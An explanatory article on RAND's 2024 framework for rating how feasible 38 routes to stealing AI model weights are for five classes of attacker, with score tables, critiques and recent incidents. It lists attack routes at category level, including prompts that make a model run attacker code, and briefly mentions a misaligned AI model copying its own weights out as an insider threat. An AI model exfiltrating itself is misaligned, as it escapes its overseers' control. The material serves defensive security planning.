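# Rating how feasible each route to stealing AI model weights is for each class of attacker

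## What weight theft is and why its routes are rated

The weights of an AI model are the numbers set by training. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding agents, starts as a fixed structure filled with more or less arbitrary numbers. Training adjusts those numbers repeatedly until the model's output fits a very large body of text and other data. The trained model's abilities come from its weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run the model. Weight theft means getting a copy of the weights without the developer's consent.

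*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) is the best-known attempt to work out who could steal model weights and how. RAND, an American nonprofit research organization, published it after interviewing 32 experts. The report lists 38 routes to the weights and rates how likely each of five classes of attacker is to succeed with each one.

### Why thieves would want the weights

A frontier model, one that matches or beats the most capable models of its day, is expensive to train but cheap to run. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, two models that newer ones have long since overtaken. By an estimate in the same report, running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words of English. Tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes.

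So a thief avoids almost all the cost of developing the model. A rival who wants to rebuild it without stealing it needs the computing power, training data and small algorithmic improvements that went into it. A thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture (the arrangement of its parts before training begins) and computers to run it on, and may be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

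Besides being worth money, stolen weights let a thief use a model without the developer's controls. A developer that offers a model over the internet can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. It can do none of this to a thief with a private copy, and it can't get the copy back. This is why weight theft concerns governments as well as shareholders. If a future model could help someone build a weapon or attack a power grid, its theft would mostly harm people who had no say in how the developer guarded it.

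Other parts of an AI system are also worth stealing, but they are harder to protect than the weights. An engineer can memorize the architecture, and many researchers and engineers need to know it for their work. Developers often scrape training data from public websites or buy it from commercial suppliers, so they never had exclusive control of it. A frontier model's weights run to terabytes, which makes unauthorized copying easier to notice and block. Few employees need to read the weights directly, and most can use the model through software that does not let them copy it.

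RAND focused on the weights because they are the most valuable part and the developer has a decent chance of defending them. The chance is no better than decent because customers expect the model to be online at all hours, so the developer cannot simply keep its main product offline.

None of this applies to a model whose weights the developer has published. Anyone can download those, and there is nothing left to guard.

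### Thirty-eight routes in nine categories

An attack vector here is one distinct way of getting closer to the weights, even if it doesn't reach them by itself. A real operation usually combines several vectors. For example, an attacker might trick an employee into revealing a password, use it to enter the company network, and then exploit a flaw in a server on that network to get further in. Security specialists call the full sequence of an attacker's actions the "kill chain". RAND includes only the steps that directly bring an attacker closer to the weights, so it leaves out attacks such as poisoning a model's training data, which can do harm but are less likely to help anyone steal the model.

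The 38 vectors fall into nine categories, and they reach well beyond hacking in the usual sense.

| Category | Number of vectors | One example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 4 | Attacking software whose owner has not installed an available fix |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Social engineering: tricking someone into giving up a password |
| Undermining the access control system itself | 4 | A backdoor that someone deliberately built into a login product |
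| Bypassing the primary security system altogether | 3 | Finding another, less secure copy of the sensitive data |
| AI-specific attack vectors | 5 | Distillation: training a new model on the outputs of the target model |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | A side-channel attack, which draws secrets from a device's power use, timing or radio emissions |
| Unauthorized physical access to systems | 7 | An armed break-in |
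| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Going through a vendor that holds sensitive information |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee |

RAND's examples range in cost and effort from a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device to a military takeover of the site. Strong defenses against one category of attack also do little against the others. A developer with flawless software can still lose its weights to a bribed administrator, and loyal staff may not prevent a theft through a supplier.

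Most of these routes are familiar to any competent security team, but some are not. RAND reports that some senior security experts did not know of certain offensive tools or presumed them infeasible, especially the tools of well-funded states. If experienced people differ that much about what is possible, a developer that relies on its own team's instincts risks overlooking a feasible route because of who happens to be on the team. If the ratings are written down, others can at least dispute them.

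### The grid and what it is for

The ratings form a grid with a row for each vector and a column for each class of attacker. The columns run from amateurs, whom RAND labels OC1 (for "operational capacity"), up to the top-priority operations of the most capable states, labelled OC5. Each of the 190 cells holds a score from 1 to 5 for how feasible the vector is for that class of attacker.

A developer first decides which class of attacker it must keep out, then reads down the column for that class. Any route that scores above the minimum of 1 is open to that class, so the developer needs some defense against it. Eight of the 38 routes score 1 for the three weaker classes and more than 1 for at least one of the two strongest. A developer can ignore those eight if it expects nothing worse than a criminal syndicate, but not if it expects a foreign intelligence service.

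Outsiders can also use the grid to check companies' security promises. In 2023 Anthropic and OpenAI each published a policy that ties safety requirements, including security, to how dangerous a model is. Policies of this type often define their levels by the attackers a model should be safe from, which makes them hard to check. Two companies could both promise to keep out organized criminals but build very different defenses because they disagree about what organized criminals can do. A shared table of ratings gives a regulator, or a rival's security team, a specific standard for checking these promises.

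RAND also sees this as more pressing because general-purpose security frameworks have moved from fixed levels toward letting each organization set its own requirements. That suits a company that risks only its own money, but it serves the public less well when the company's failure would harm everyone else.

A security team given a fixed list may work through it and stop thinking about its own circumstances. RAND acknowledges this risk and says its recommendations are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Companies and lawmakers may still treat them as such, because a numbered list of requirements is useful to anyone drafting a rule.

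RAND defines a security level (SL) for each class of attacker. A system at SL1 can probably thwart amateurs, and a system at SL2 can probably thwart most professional but opportunistic attacks. SL3 is meant to stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders. SL4 is meant to stop most standard operations by the leading state hacking organizations, and SL5 is meant to stop those organizations' top-priority operations. The levels are cumulative, so a developer aiming for SL3 must first put in place everything that SL1 and SL2 require.

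### A thin public record

Analysts cannot fill in the grid by counting attempts and successes, because documented thefts of weights are too rare. In 2024 RAND knew of one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time had irreversibly leaked. Meta's LLaMA spread online in early 2023, and in January 2024 the chief executive of the French developer Mistral confirmed the leak of a model that performed nearly as well as GPT-4.

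Meta had already given LLaMA to outside researchers, and Mistral had given its model to a customer, before the files leaked. The two cases show that weights can leak permanently, and they may also be relevant to the rows for extra copies and approved access. But nobody had to break into a guarded data center to get either model, so the cases don't show how hard that would be.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The report surveys the evidence and draws on advisers from more than 30 countries and international organizations.

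The nearest thing to a case since then happened in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 business customers. Intruders got in twice, first with internal Fireworks credentials and then by breaking into an outside cloud provider and moving from there to the company's development machines. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that the company found the damage extended to "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), on the Chinese technology site DoNews, more specifically lists unfinished model weights among the data the intruders reached.

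It would be a stretch to call this the first confirmed theft of a frontier model, because the weights were incomplete, they belonged to a few customers whom the press reports don't name, and the intruders were probably after something else. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that a financially motivated criminal group carried out the first breach. Fireworks says both breaches were part of a wave of "LLMjacking", in which criminals hijack a company's paid access to AI models and resell it. The accounts differ on which breach exposed the models. Claims Journal ties the exposure to the first, while 杨 links the wider loss of customer data to the second.

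The episode is still relevant to the grid because criminals with no known state backing used stolen credentials and a compromised supplier, both on RAND's list, to reach someone's weights. As of early December 2026, no leading developer appears to have publicly confirmed a theft of its own weights.

There is much more public evidence of copying by imitation. In September 2026 three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA, said that six China-based AI firms had run large distillation campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation has its own row because RAND counts "mimicry" of a model's weights as part of the problem. But distillation produces a different model with some of the original's abilities, without access to the original weights file,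 so the campaigns are good evidence for only one of the 38 rows.

### Reasoning without cases

How much the lack of confirmed thefts should reassure a developer depends on the attacker. The LLaMA leak became known because anyone could download the files. An intelligence service that wanted to study or use a rival's model would have every reason to keep the theft secret. RAND points out that most intrusions by advanced, persistent attackers go on for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed added that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. An analyst who counted only detected operations would therefore systematically underrate the strongest attackers.

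This argument is a reason to distrust a low count for the right-hand columns of the grid, but it doesn't provide a better number. Given the secrecy, there could have been a dozen successful thefts or none. Even a thoroughly documented theft would provide evidence about only a few of the 190 cells, since it would involve one attacker and a handful of vectors.

Analysts mostly reason from attacks on other targets. RAND listed a vector if there was evidence that someone had used it successfully against a real digital system. Failing that, it accepted a vector if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts reported real uses that had left no public evidence. The vast majority of the 38 vectors have been used in practice. The victims of such attacks include US intelligence agencies, the Iranian nuclear program, Google and Microsoft, all of which had invested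 heavily in security.

An AI developer is fairly similar to those victims, because it relies on much the same laptops, cloud services and fallible employees as any other technology company. But model weights are much larger than many other stolen secrets. A thief can copy out a password file or a folder of source code through a channel that carries very little data, but terabytes of weights may be too large for it. A route that worked well for stealing small secrets could therefore be less useful for stealing weights, at least from a developer that monitors how much data leaves its network.

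For evidence beyond past attacks on other targets, analysts ask experts for their judgment and try to combine the answers. They score the effort an attack demands using points systems borrowed from product security. They also study hacking tools leaked from state agencies, court cases against employees who passed secrets to foreign governments, and laboratory demonstrations of attacks that nobody has yet caught in use. Where a company allows it, they can look at the results of break-in attempts by testers it hired.

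## The five classes of attacker

The columns of RAND's grid describe attacking operations by size rather than naming particular enemies. Duggan, Gaines and Veitch argued for this approach in *Categorizing threat*, written in 2007 at Sandia, a US national laboratory. There were already too many attackers for a defender to list what each could do and then build against the most relevant. Governments also classified most of the detailed information about the strongest attackers, so the companies running critical infrastructure had little to plan from. A defender can plan against a generic class without the full list or the classified information.

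RAND worked out its five classes of operational capacity in consultation with experts.

| Class | RAND's title | People | Time | Budget | What the operation starts with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | 1, with limited professional expertise in security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access to the target |
| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | 1, broadly capable in security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal infrastructure, no access |
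| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure, no access; insiders have far less skill and money but significant access |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, plus state resources such as legal cover and the interception of communications |
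| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access developed over decades, plus the same state resources |

Infrastructure here means what the attackers have on the first day, such as servers, hacking tools and machines they took over earlier. The "several professions" of OC4 include hackers, spies and people trained in physical operations.

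RAND defines each class as operations "roughly less capable than or comparable to" the team in the table, so the figures are upper limits on capability. An analyst asks whether an operation could achieve about as much as ten professionals with a million dollars, rather than counting its staff. One person who uses AI agents to do a team's work could therefore belong in OC3. The definitions also override the class titles, which are only examples of who might fall into each class. Because the classes mark thresholds along a continuum, two careful analysts can place a borderline operation differently without either being wrong.

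### One attacker in several columns

The scale classifies operations, so the same attacker can appear in more than one column. An untargeted or low-priority attack by a capable hacker group falls in OC2. When an experienced hacker uses the same attack on thousands of strangers ("spray and pray"), the operation falls in OC1.

This matters most for states. RAND estimates that each of the top states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the handful those states care about most. For comparison, RAND cites a press report that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. A single OC5 operation can cost up to $1 billion, as much as a hundred OC4 operations at their ceiling of $10 million each.

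So a developer that knows a particular state wants its weights still doesn't know which column to read. That depends on how highly the state ranks the weights among everything else it wants, which the developer can only guess and which can change when a new model comes out. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a nonprofit industry task force, copies the OC5 figures for its own threat model, which mainly concerns a lab close to fully automating AI research. States would have strong incentives to acquire a model that could do that, or to keep it from a rival, but this is a forecast about their priorities. Someone could accept every figure in RAND's definition of OC5 and still doubt that a given model would attract such an operation.

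### The size of the steps

The budget ceiling rises tenfold from OC1 to OC2, a hundredfold to OC3, tenfold to OC4, and a hundredfold to OC5. The two large jumps make OC3 and OC5 very wide classes. OC3 includes both a gang with $20,000 and a syndicate with $1 million, and OC5 includes both an operation with $15 million and one with $1 billion.

RAND's scores describe whichever member of a class is most capable of the attack in question, so a developer that faces a weaker member will prepare for a stronger one. Erring in that direction is usually sensible, but it is less helpful in the top class. A $15 million operation falls in that class, which is matched with a level of protection called SL5, though something a little beyond SL4 might be enough to stop it. RAND judged in 2024 that no developer could yet achieve SL5.

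The budgets are also a weaker guide to the upper classes than they seem. OC3 has $1 million for ten people and OC4 has $10 million for a hundred, so both have $100,000 per person. But OC4's money has to last a year instead of several months, so a standard state operation has less to spend per person each month than a crime syndicate. The state's advantages are its wider range of skills, its legal powers and the tools it already owns. RAND makes a related point about analysts who estimate the feasibility of an attack from its price, for example by reckoning that a way of breaking into the Chrome browser costs $500,000. A state that has already developed such a tool can reuse it many times for much less than that each time.

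### Nested classes and the place of insiders

By definition, each class has all the capacities of the classes below it. A stronger class never scores lower than a weaker one in any of the grid's 38 rows. RAND has to assume this ordering because its security levels are cumulative. If criminals could do things that spies could not, a developer that kept out spies might still lose its weights to criminals.

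The assumption that the classes are nested is easy to accept for most hacking techniques, since an intelligence agency can send a deceptive email at least as well as a gang can. It is harder to accept for access, because OC3 includes insiders. Taken literally, nesting gives every foreign agency in OC4 the access of a senior member of the developer's research team. An agency with a year and trained recruiters may well obtain that, but it first has to find someone willing to help, whereas a disgruntled employee already has access.

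RAND acknowledges that OC3 is its most diverse class. It grouped insiders with crime syndicates because defending robustly against either takes a comparable level of investment, although the measures only partly overlap. The other classes group attackers by what they can do rather than by the investment needed to stop them.

The OC3 column may describe an attacker who doesn't exist. Each score reflects the most capable member of the class, so the insider presumably determines the score in some rows and the syndicate in others. Together, the scores seem to describe ten professional hackers who also hold a senior researcher's credentials. A syndicate that bribed the right employee would come close to this, but a developer worried only about its own staff can't tell from the column which scores apply to insiders.

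The grouping also leaves a gap at lower security levels. A developer that aims for SL2 plans against OC2, so its plan leaves out insiders, though RAND warns that they are one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. A lone senior employee needs no budget or team and perhaps only a few days, so the attempt would count as OC1 on every measure except access. A small company that reads the class titles in order could easily conclude that insiders are a problem for later, even though the first engineer it hires is already an insider.

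The scale also doesn't distinguish between insiders. An administrator who can read the weights directly may need no other attack vector, while an employee with only office access still has to find a way to reach them. Thiergart and colleagues address this by rating staff on a separate five-level scale, based on their access to the protected models and critical infrastructure. They also count a misaligned or compromised AI model that tries to copy itself out as a distinct form of insider threat, to which RAND's measures of headcount and budget hardly apply.

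An employee's class can change, too. Someone who steals alone is an OC3 threat, but if a foreign intelligence service recruits the same person, the theft becomes part of an OC4 or OC5 operation. The rule of sorting operations works well here because the recruited employee has professional help getting the data out and somewhere to send it.

### Three more cases that fit badly

Commercial spyware firms sell hacking tools and services, often to governments. OASIS's *STIX v2.1* (2025), a standard format for sharing information about cyberattacks, lists such sellers as a separate type of attacker. It notes that they often do not choose the targets and work for others who direct the attacks. A classification on RAND's scale should cover the firm and its customer together, because their joint operation combines the customer's money and purpose with the firm's skill and tools.

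A private customer who rents hacking capabilities from a firm does not fit any single column of RAND's ratings. RAND gives OC3 a 2 and OC4 a 4 for direct access to many zero-days, the software flaws that vendors and defenders do not yet know about, and the same scores for eavesdropping and wiretaps. With a million dollars, the customer might rent zero-day access close to a 4, because the firm spreads its development costs over many buyers. But the purchase would not include a state's access to telephone and internet networks, so the wiretap score should stay near 2.

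A terrorist group with plenty of money but few hackers is also hard to classify. RAND places well-resourced terrorist organizations in OC3. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) estimates that Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult behind the 1995 nerve gas attack, spent roughly $69 million in 2026 dollars on its sarin program. A group that spent as much on stealing weights would far exceed the OC4 budget ceiling, though its members might have only amateur computer skills. Its class depends on how quickly it could turn money into skill, perhaps by hiring the kind of firm just described, but RAND's definitions include no rule for weighing budget against skill.

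RAND also gives OC3 a 1, the lowest possible score, for an armed break-in. One would expect a higher score if OC3 includes terrorists and its scores reflect its most capable member. Perhaps the experts thought that gunmen could seize a data center but would not get terabytes of weights out of it. They may also have pictured hackers when they considered OC3.

The scale fits a state acting on its own soil worst. RAND says that most of its analysis of states assumes a foreign country trying to copy the weights in secret. It adds that developers will have a significantly harder time than its discussion implies in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power at home. A government that can send police into a building or threaten to jail an engineer may not need a thousand specialists or a billion dollars. Such an operation could fall into one of the lowest classes based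 on the resources it uses, although few developers could resist it. RAND gives a military takeover a score of only 2, even in the OC5 column, which makes sense only if the army has to come from abroad.

### Scales that keep skill and money apart

Several of these cases go wrong because one number has to stand for both skill and resources. STIX records the two separately. Its seven levels of sophistication are none, minimal, intermediate, advanced, expert, innovator and strategic. They range from people who launch tools they do not understand, through those who can write their own tools for known flaws, to state actors who plant flaws in commercial products before anyone buys them. Resources are graded as individual, club, contest, team, organization or government. OASIS, the standards body behind STIX, explains that a brilliant attacker may have almost no resources, while one with minimal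 skill may have those of an organized crime ring.

The STIX skill scale is meant to exclude resources, but its upper levels include them. STIX describes "innovators" as typically well-funded professionals who work in teams, and it reserves the top level of skill for states. This gives some support to RAND's approach, since it suggests that skill and resources go together at the top, because very few people can plant a flaw in someone else's product line without an institution behind them. Separate lists are more useful lower down, where a talented teenager and a rich amateur are both realistic.

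Zhang rates an attacker on six attributes, each with four or five tiers: technical sophistication, prior domain knowledge, organizational capacity, operational infrastructure, financial capacity and time horizon. Zhang built the taxonomy for the misuse of models whose weights anyone can download, so "technical sophistication" means skill with AI models. The taxonomy draws partly on RAND's classes, and most of its attributes carry over to theft fairly easily.

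One of Zhang's examples is a group of five criminals with between $50,000 and $1 million, their own infrastructure and a time horizon of between a day and a week. On RAND's scale, the group's budget matches OC3, its time horizon matches OC1 and its size falls between OC2 and OC3. Zhang calls such a profile "jagged" and argues that a single label like "moderately capable" would hide the differences that matter.

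Zhang also took the money bands from records of what attackers have spent. Nearly all of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000. The September 11 attacks cost roughly $900,000 in 2026 dollars, which would fit within OC3's budget. Zhang places the campaigns of Conti, a ransomware gang, between $1 million and $10 million. On money alone, this would put Conti outside the class RAND named after crime syndicates. However, a campaign can include many operations, and RAND's budgets are for one. Zhang treats the top band, above $10 million, as preliminary because few cases are on record.

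### Why RAND kept one scale

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the US Defense Department, had already ranked attackers on a single ladder. Security Affairs' *US nation’s military considered unprepared for a cyber-conflict* describes the board's hierarchy as taking both skill and resources into account. Attackers in tiers I and II mainly exploit known flaws, and those in tiers III and IV have more money and expertise. The board's *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* concluded that protecting every military system from the most advanced threats was neither feasible nor affordable, so somebody has to decide which systems get protection against which attackers. Ranking the attackers makes that decision much easier.

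RAND gives a similar reason. AI companies and policymakers want to raise security in steps as models become more dangerous, so they need attackers ranked in steps too. RAND concedes that the scale is a simplification. It advises readers to pick the class that best fits a threat, then adjust their defenses where the threat differs from the description. Defending against the spyware firm's customer, for instance, would require OC3 defenses with a few rows raised to OC4.

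Using one scale also keeps the number of scores manageable, though RAND does not make this argument. RAND's grid already needs 190 scores. Combining STIX's seven levels of skill with its six levels of resources would give 42 classes and 1,596 scores. Zhang's six attributes allow 12,500 different profiles, or 475,000 scores. Most of RAND's experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, so they could only have guessed at the scores in a grid that large. The result would have been worse than a coarse table that several people had argued over.

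A single scale with figures is also more precise than much of what companies write for themselves. Zhang read the safety policies of twelve frontier developers and found terms such as "low-skilled" and "well-resourced" with no defined boundary between them. Some policies described no attacker at all. These passages are about the misuse of models, not theft.

However, others can use RAND's labels without their definitions. Google DeepMind's safety framework, which Zhang quotes, says that the people who would gain most from a model's help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons are low- to medium-resourced actors, who are unlikely to pose a substantial threat of theft "at the level of RAND OC3 groups". That is probably true of outside groups, but OC3 also covers insiders, so it would include an extremist with no money who has a research job at the company.

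## What a feasibility score means and what the 2024 table says

Each score in RAND's grid stands for a range of probabilities that an attack will succeed. A 1 means up to 20%, a 2 means 20–40%, a 3 means 40–60%, a 4 means 60–80% and a 5 means more than 80%.

These ranges are wide, which matters most at the bottom of the scale. An attack that would work one time in a thousand scores 1, as does one that would work one time in six. If a model could help someone build a weapon, its developer would care a great deal which of these was a criminal gang's chance of getting closer to the weights. RAND calls attacks that score 1 "likely infeasible", a strong phrase for something that might succeed almost one time in five. A rise from 55% to 65% changes the score from 3 to 4, though it would change few developers' plans.

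Narrower bands at the low end would help only if experts could tell a 1% chance from a 10% chance. They probably can't for attacks that states keep secret, so RAND may have lost little by using five equal bands.

### The conditions behind each score

A probability of success means little unless the reader knows who is attacking, what the target is and what counts as success. RAND defines all three in a note on how to read the scores, and it gave its experts the same definitions so that they would all answer the same question.

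Each score is for a single operation against a single target. It isn't the chance that anyone in the class will ever succeed, which is higher if many operations try.

The target is an average technology company with only widely available security, which RAND equates with SL1. A company at that level uses a cloud provider's data centers, updates its software moderately often and makes employees log in with more than a password. It logs access to sensitive systems and gives new staff basic security training. RAND doesn't require outside reviewers until SL2 or a program against insider threats until SL3. According to RAND, SL1 reliably stops only the most trivial attackers.

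Some attacks consist of defeating a particular defense, and for those RAND assumes that the target has the defense. A score for getting into a network cut off from the internet, for instance, makes sense only if the company has such a network, and an average company may not. The assumption is reasonable, but it means that the scores don't all apply to the same kind of company. A top-priority state operation scores only 3 for breaking through physical hardware security, but that score is for attacking a company that already has hardware protection. It doesn't show that hardware attacks are a lesser worry for a company without it.

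An attack counts as a success if it helps the attacker move toward the weights, even if the attacker still needs several more attacks to finish the theft. RAND's example is a software flaw that lets an attacker run code on some company device. Exploiting the flaw counts if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, but not if the device has no useful permissions.

The SolarWinds hack, which began in 2019, shows how much this rule can change the number of successes counted. The RAND report's first author says in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* that the attackers installed backdoors in 18,000 organizations. Counting every backdoor would give 18,000 successes, but RAND's rule counts only those that bring the attackers closer to what they want to steal.

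The attacker is whichever member of the class is most capable of the attack. A footnote to the table instead describes the attacker as a "single arbitrary actor" from the class. In a class as wide as OC3, an arbitrary member might be a disgruntled employee who can't hack at all. The first definition is safer to use because it is in the note RAND gave its experts.

The scores also describe feasibility at the time, which was 2024, and RAND marked seven of the rows as liable to change very rapidly.

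### Three probabilities in one

For an attack to succeed, the target must have the weakness, the attacker must be able to exploit it, and the attacker must be willing to go ahead. RAND defines the score as the chance that all three are true:

P(success) = P(the weakness exists) × P(the attacker can exploit it, if it exists) × P(the attacker goes ahead, if able to)

The product of three probabilities can be much lower than any one of them. If each is 80%, the product is 51%, a score of 3. If each is 50%, the product is 12.5%, a score of 1.

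The second term includes the ability to carry out any attacks that must come first. For example, an intruder must have some illegitimate access to a network before expanding it. A crime syndicate's score of 5 for expanding its access therefore already accounts for the difficulty of getting in. An analyst can't estimate the chance of a whole operation by multiplying the scores for its steps, because that would count the early steps twice. RAND also notes that scoring attacks one at a time leaves out an attacker's skill at combining them.

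### The scores

These 15 rows come from all nine categories.

| Category | Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | Exploiting software whose owner has not installed an available fix | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Running unauthorized code | Finding and exploiting individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Compromising existing credentials | Social engineering | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
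| Undermining the access control system | Intentional backdoors | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Bypassing the primary security system | Incorrect settings or security policies that nobody carried out | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Bypassing the primary security system | Additional, less secure copies of the data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| AI-specific | Prompts that make a model run an attacker's code | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
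| AI-specific | Distillation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | Reaching networks cut off from the internet | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | Side-channel attacks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Unauthorized physical access | Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Unauthorized physical access | Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Supply chain | Services and equipment the company uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
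| Human intelligence | Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Human intelligence | Candidate placement: getting an agent hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The other 23 rows follow similar patterns. Counting all 38 vectors by score gives this picture:

| Score | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 9 | 20 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 11 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 11 | 7 |
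| 2 | 7 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| 1 | 28 | 23 | 9 | 1 | 0 |

Amateurs (OC1) score above 1 in only ten rows. Many of those attacks depend on the defender's mistakes, such as old software, passwords left where others can find them, wrong settings and forgotten copies of the data. A lone professional (OC2) scores higher than an amateur in only nine rows, and by a single point each time.

The average score rises most between OC2 and OC3, from 1.6 to 2.7. Bribery and extortion both go from 1 to 4, the biggest jump between neighboring classes in the table. Four vectors score 1, 2, 4, 5 and 5 from OC1 to OC5: individual zero-days, tampering with machine-learning components, attacks through the services and equipment a company uses, and attacks through outside code that it builds into its own. Some of the rise at OC3 may come from insiders rather than syndicates. For instance, direct physical access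 to sensitive systems goes from 1 to 3, and an employee may already have a badge.

Nine vectors score 1 for every class up to OC3 and higher for at least one of the two state classes. Besides the backdoors, side channels, armed break-ins, military takeovers and candidate placement in the table above, they include:

- evading physical access controls
- breaking through hardware security
- model extraction, which means working out the weights from a model's answers
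- gaining a financial or legal hold over the company and using it to force access

RAND counts eight such vectors in its text, but its table has nine. RAND's summary says that about a dozen are probably infeasible for nonstate attackers. The differences are small, but they are a reason to check any of these totals against the table's rows before quoting it.

The extra resources of OC5 matter most outside ordinary hacking. Six rows rise by two points between OC4 and OC5, and none of them is in the four hacking categories. They cover disconnected networks, physical access controls, armed break-ins, planted employees, leverage over the company, and access that the company approves. Many of the hacking rows have little or no room to rise, because a standard state operation already scores 4 or 5.

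Even the strongest states score 3 or less in nine rows, including three of the four that attack the access control system itself. The experts apparently thought a good access control system was hard to break but much easier to bypass, since bribery, suppliers and spare copies of the data all score 5 for these states. Incorrect settings also score no higher than 3, probably because even an attacker with a thousand specialists can exploit them only if they exist.

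### One row in full

The row for individual zero-days is a useful example because these flaws have a market price. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues report in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), RAND's follow-up on protecting research ideas rather than weights, that they sell for between $10,000 and $2.5 million, depending on the product. They also cite an earlier RAND finding that an average of 6.9 years passes between when an exploit developer discovers such a flaw and when someone else publicly discloses it. A buyer may therefore get years of use from one.

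OC1 scores 1, which means that one person with several days and $1,000 has at most a 20% chance of using a zero-day to get closer to an average company's weights. The cheapest flaws on the market cost ten times this budget, so the amateur would have to find one alone. The score describes a single attacker, so if thousands of amateurs look for zero-days, some may well find one.

**OC2 scores 2.** A capable professional working alone has a 20–40% chance of success. The $10,000 budget is just enough for the cheapest flaws on the market, and several weeks is a more realistic time to search for one. The score doesn't show whether the experts expected this attacker to buy a flaw or find one. A developer might want to know, because lower prices would make buying easier, while better tools would make searching easier.

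**OC3 scores 4.** The chance rises to 60–80% for ten experienced professionals with several months and $1 million. They could buy several cheaper flaws but not the most expensive ones. The score describes the syndicate because the syndicate is presumably the member of the class best at this attack. It doesn't mean that an angry researcher with no hacking experience, who is in the same class, has a 60% chance of finding a zero-day. The researcher may not need one.

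**OC4 scores 5**, which means a standard state operation has a better than 80% chance of getting at least one useful step closer to the weights this way. Its chance of stealing them is lower, because it would still have to find them, gain read access and copy terabytes of data without anyone stopping it.

OC5 also scores 5, but the two state classes could still differ in how good they are at this, because an 82% chance and a 99% chance both count as a 5. Their scores do differ in the next row of RAND's table, which covers direct access to zero-days at scale. There, OC4 scores 4 and OC5 scores 5.

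### Can't or won't

The three-part definition makes high scores more informative than low ones. A product of probabilities can't be larger than any of its parts, so a 4 implies at least a 60% chance of each part: that the weakness exists, that the attacker can exploit it, and that the attacker would go ahead. A 1 means only that success is unlikely. The weakness may be rare, the attack may be difficult, or the attacker may not think it worth the risk.

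The scores for military takeover, 1 for OC4 and 2 for OC5, show why this is a problem. Many armies could presumably seize an ordinary company's data center if they were willing to fight for it, so the low scores must mostly reflect a belief that few governments would start a war over one company's model. That belief could become outdated within weeks if a war had already begun or a new model looked likely to decide one, even if no army had become more capable. A developer has reason to watch for such changes only if it reads the 1 as a judgment about willingness rather than ability.

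An armed break-in gets a 4 for OC5. By RAND's definition, this means a state running a top-priority operation would probably send armed people into a technology company if it couldn't steal the weights any other way. The experts may be right, but this is a judgment about foreign policy, and knowledge of computer security doesn't help much in making it.

Willingness may also explain the puzzling score of 1 for armed break-ins at OC3. A syndicate that makes its money online has little reason to risk a gunfight, while a terrorist group might be quite willing to. RAND's scoring rule doesn't cover cases where the most capable group in a class isn't the most willing.

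Still, there is a good argument for including willingness in the score. If the score measured ability alone, a military takeover would get a 4 or 5 in both state columns, and a small company might conclude that it had to prepare for one. Developers have limited money and should spend it on defending against attacks that someone might carry out. RAND also defines willingness narrowly, as whether the attacker would accept the costs and risks of an attack when it is necessary for stealing the weights. The score doesn't measure how likely the attacker is to want the weights, so a 5 doesn't predict that anyone will try.

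Adding a letter beside each score of 1 would keep this advantage and remove much of the confusion. The letter could show whether the experts thought that the attackers couldn't carry out the attack, wouldn't do so, or would rarely find the weakness. Only 61 of the 190 cells would need one. Readers would then know which low scores depend on politics and which depend on technology.

### An average company and a frontier laboratory

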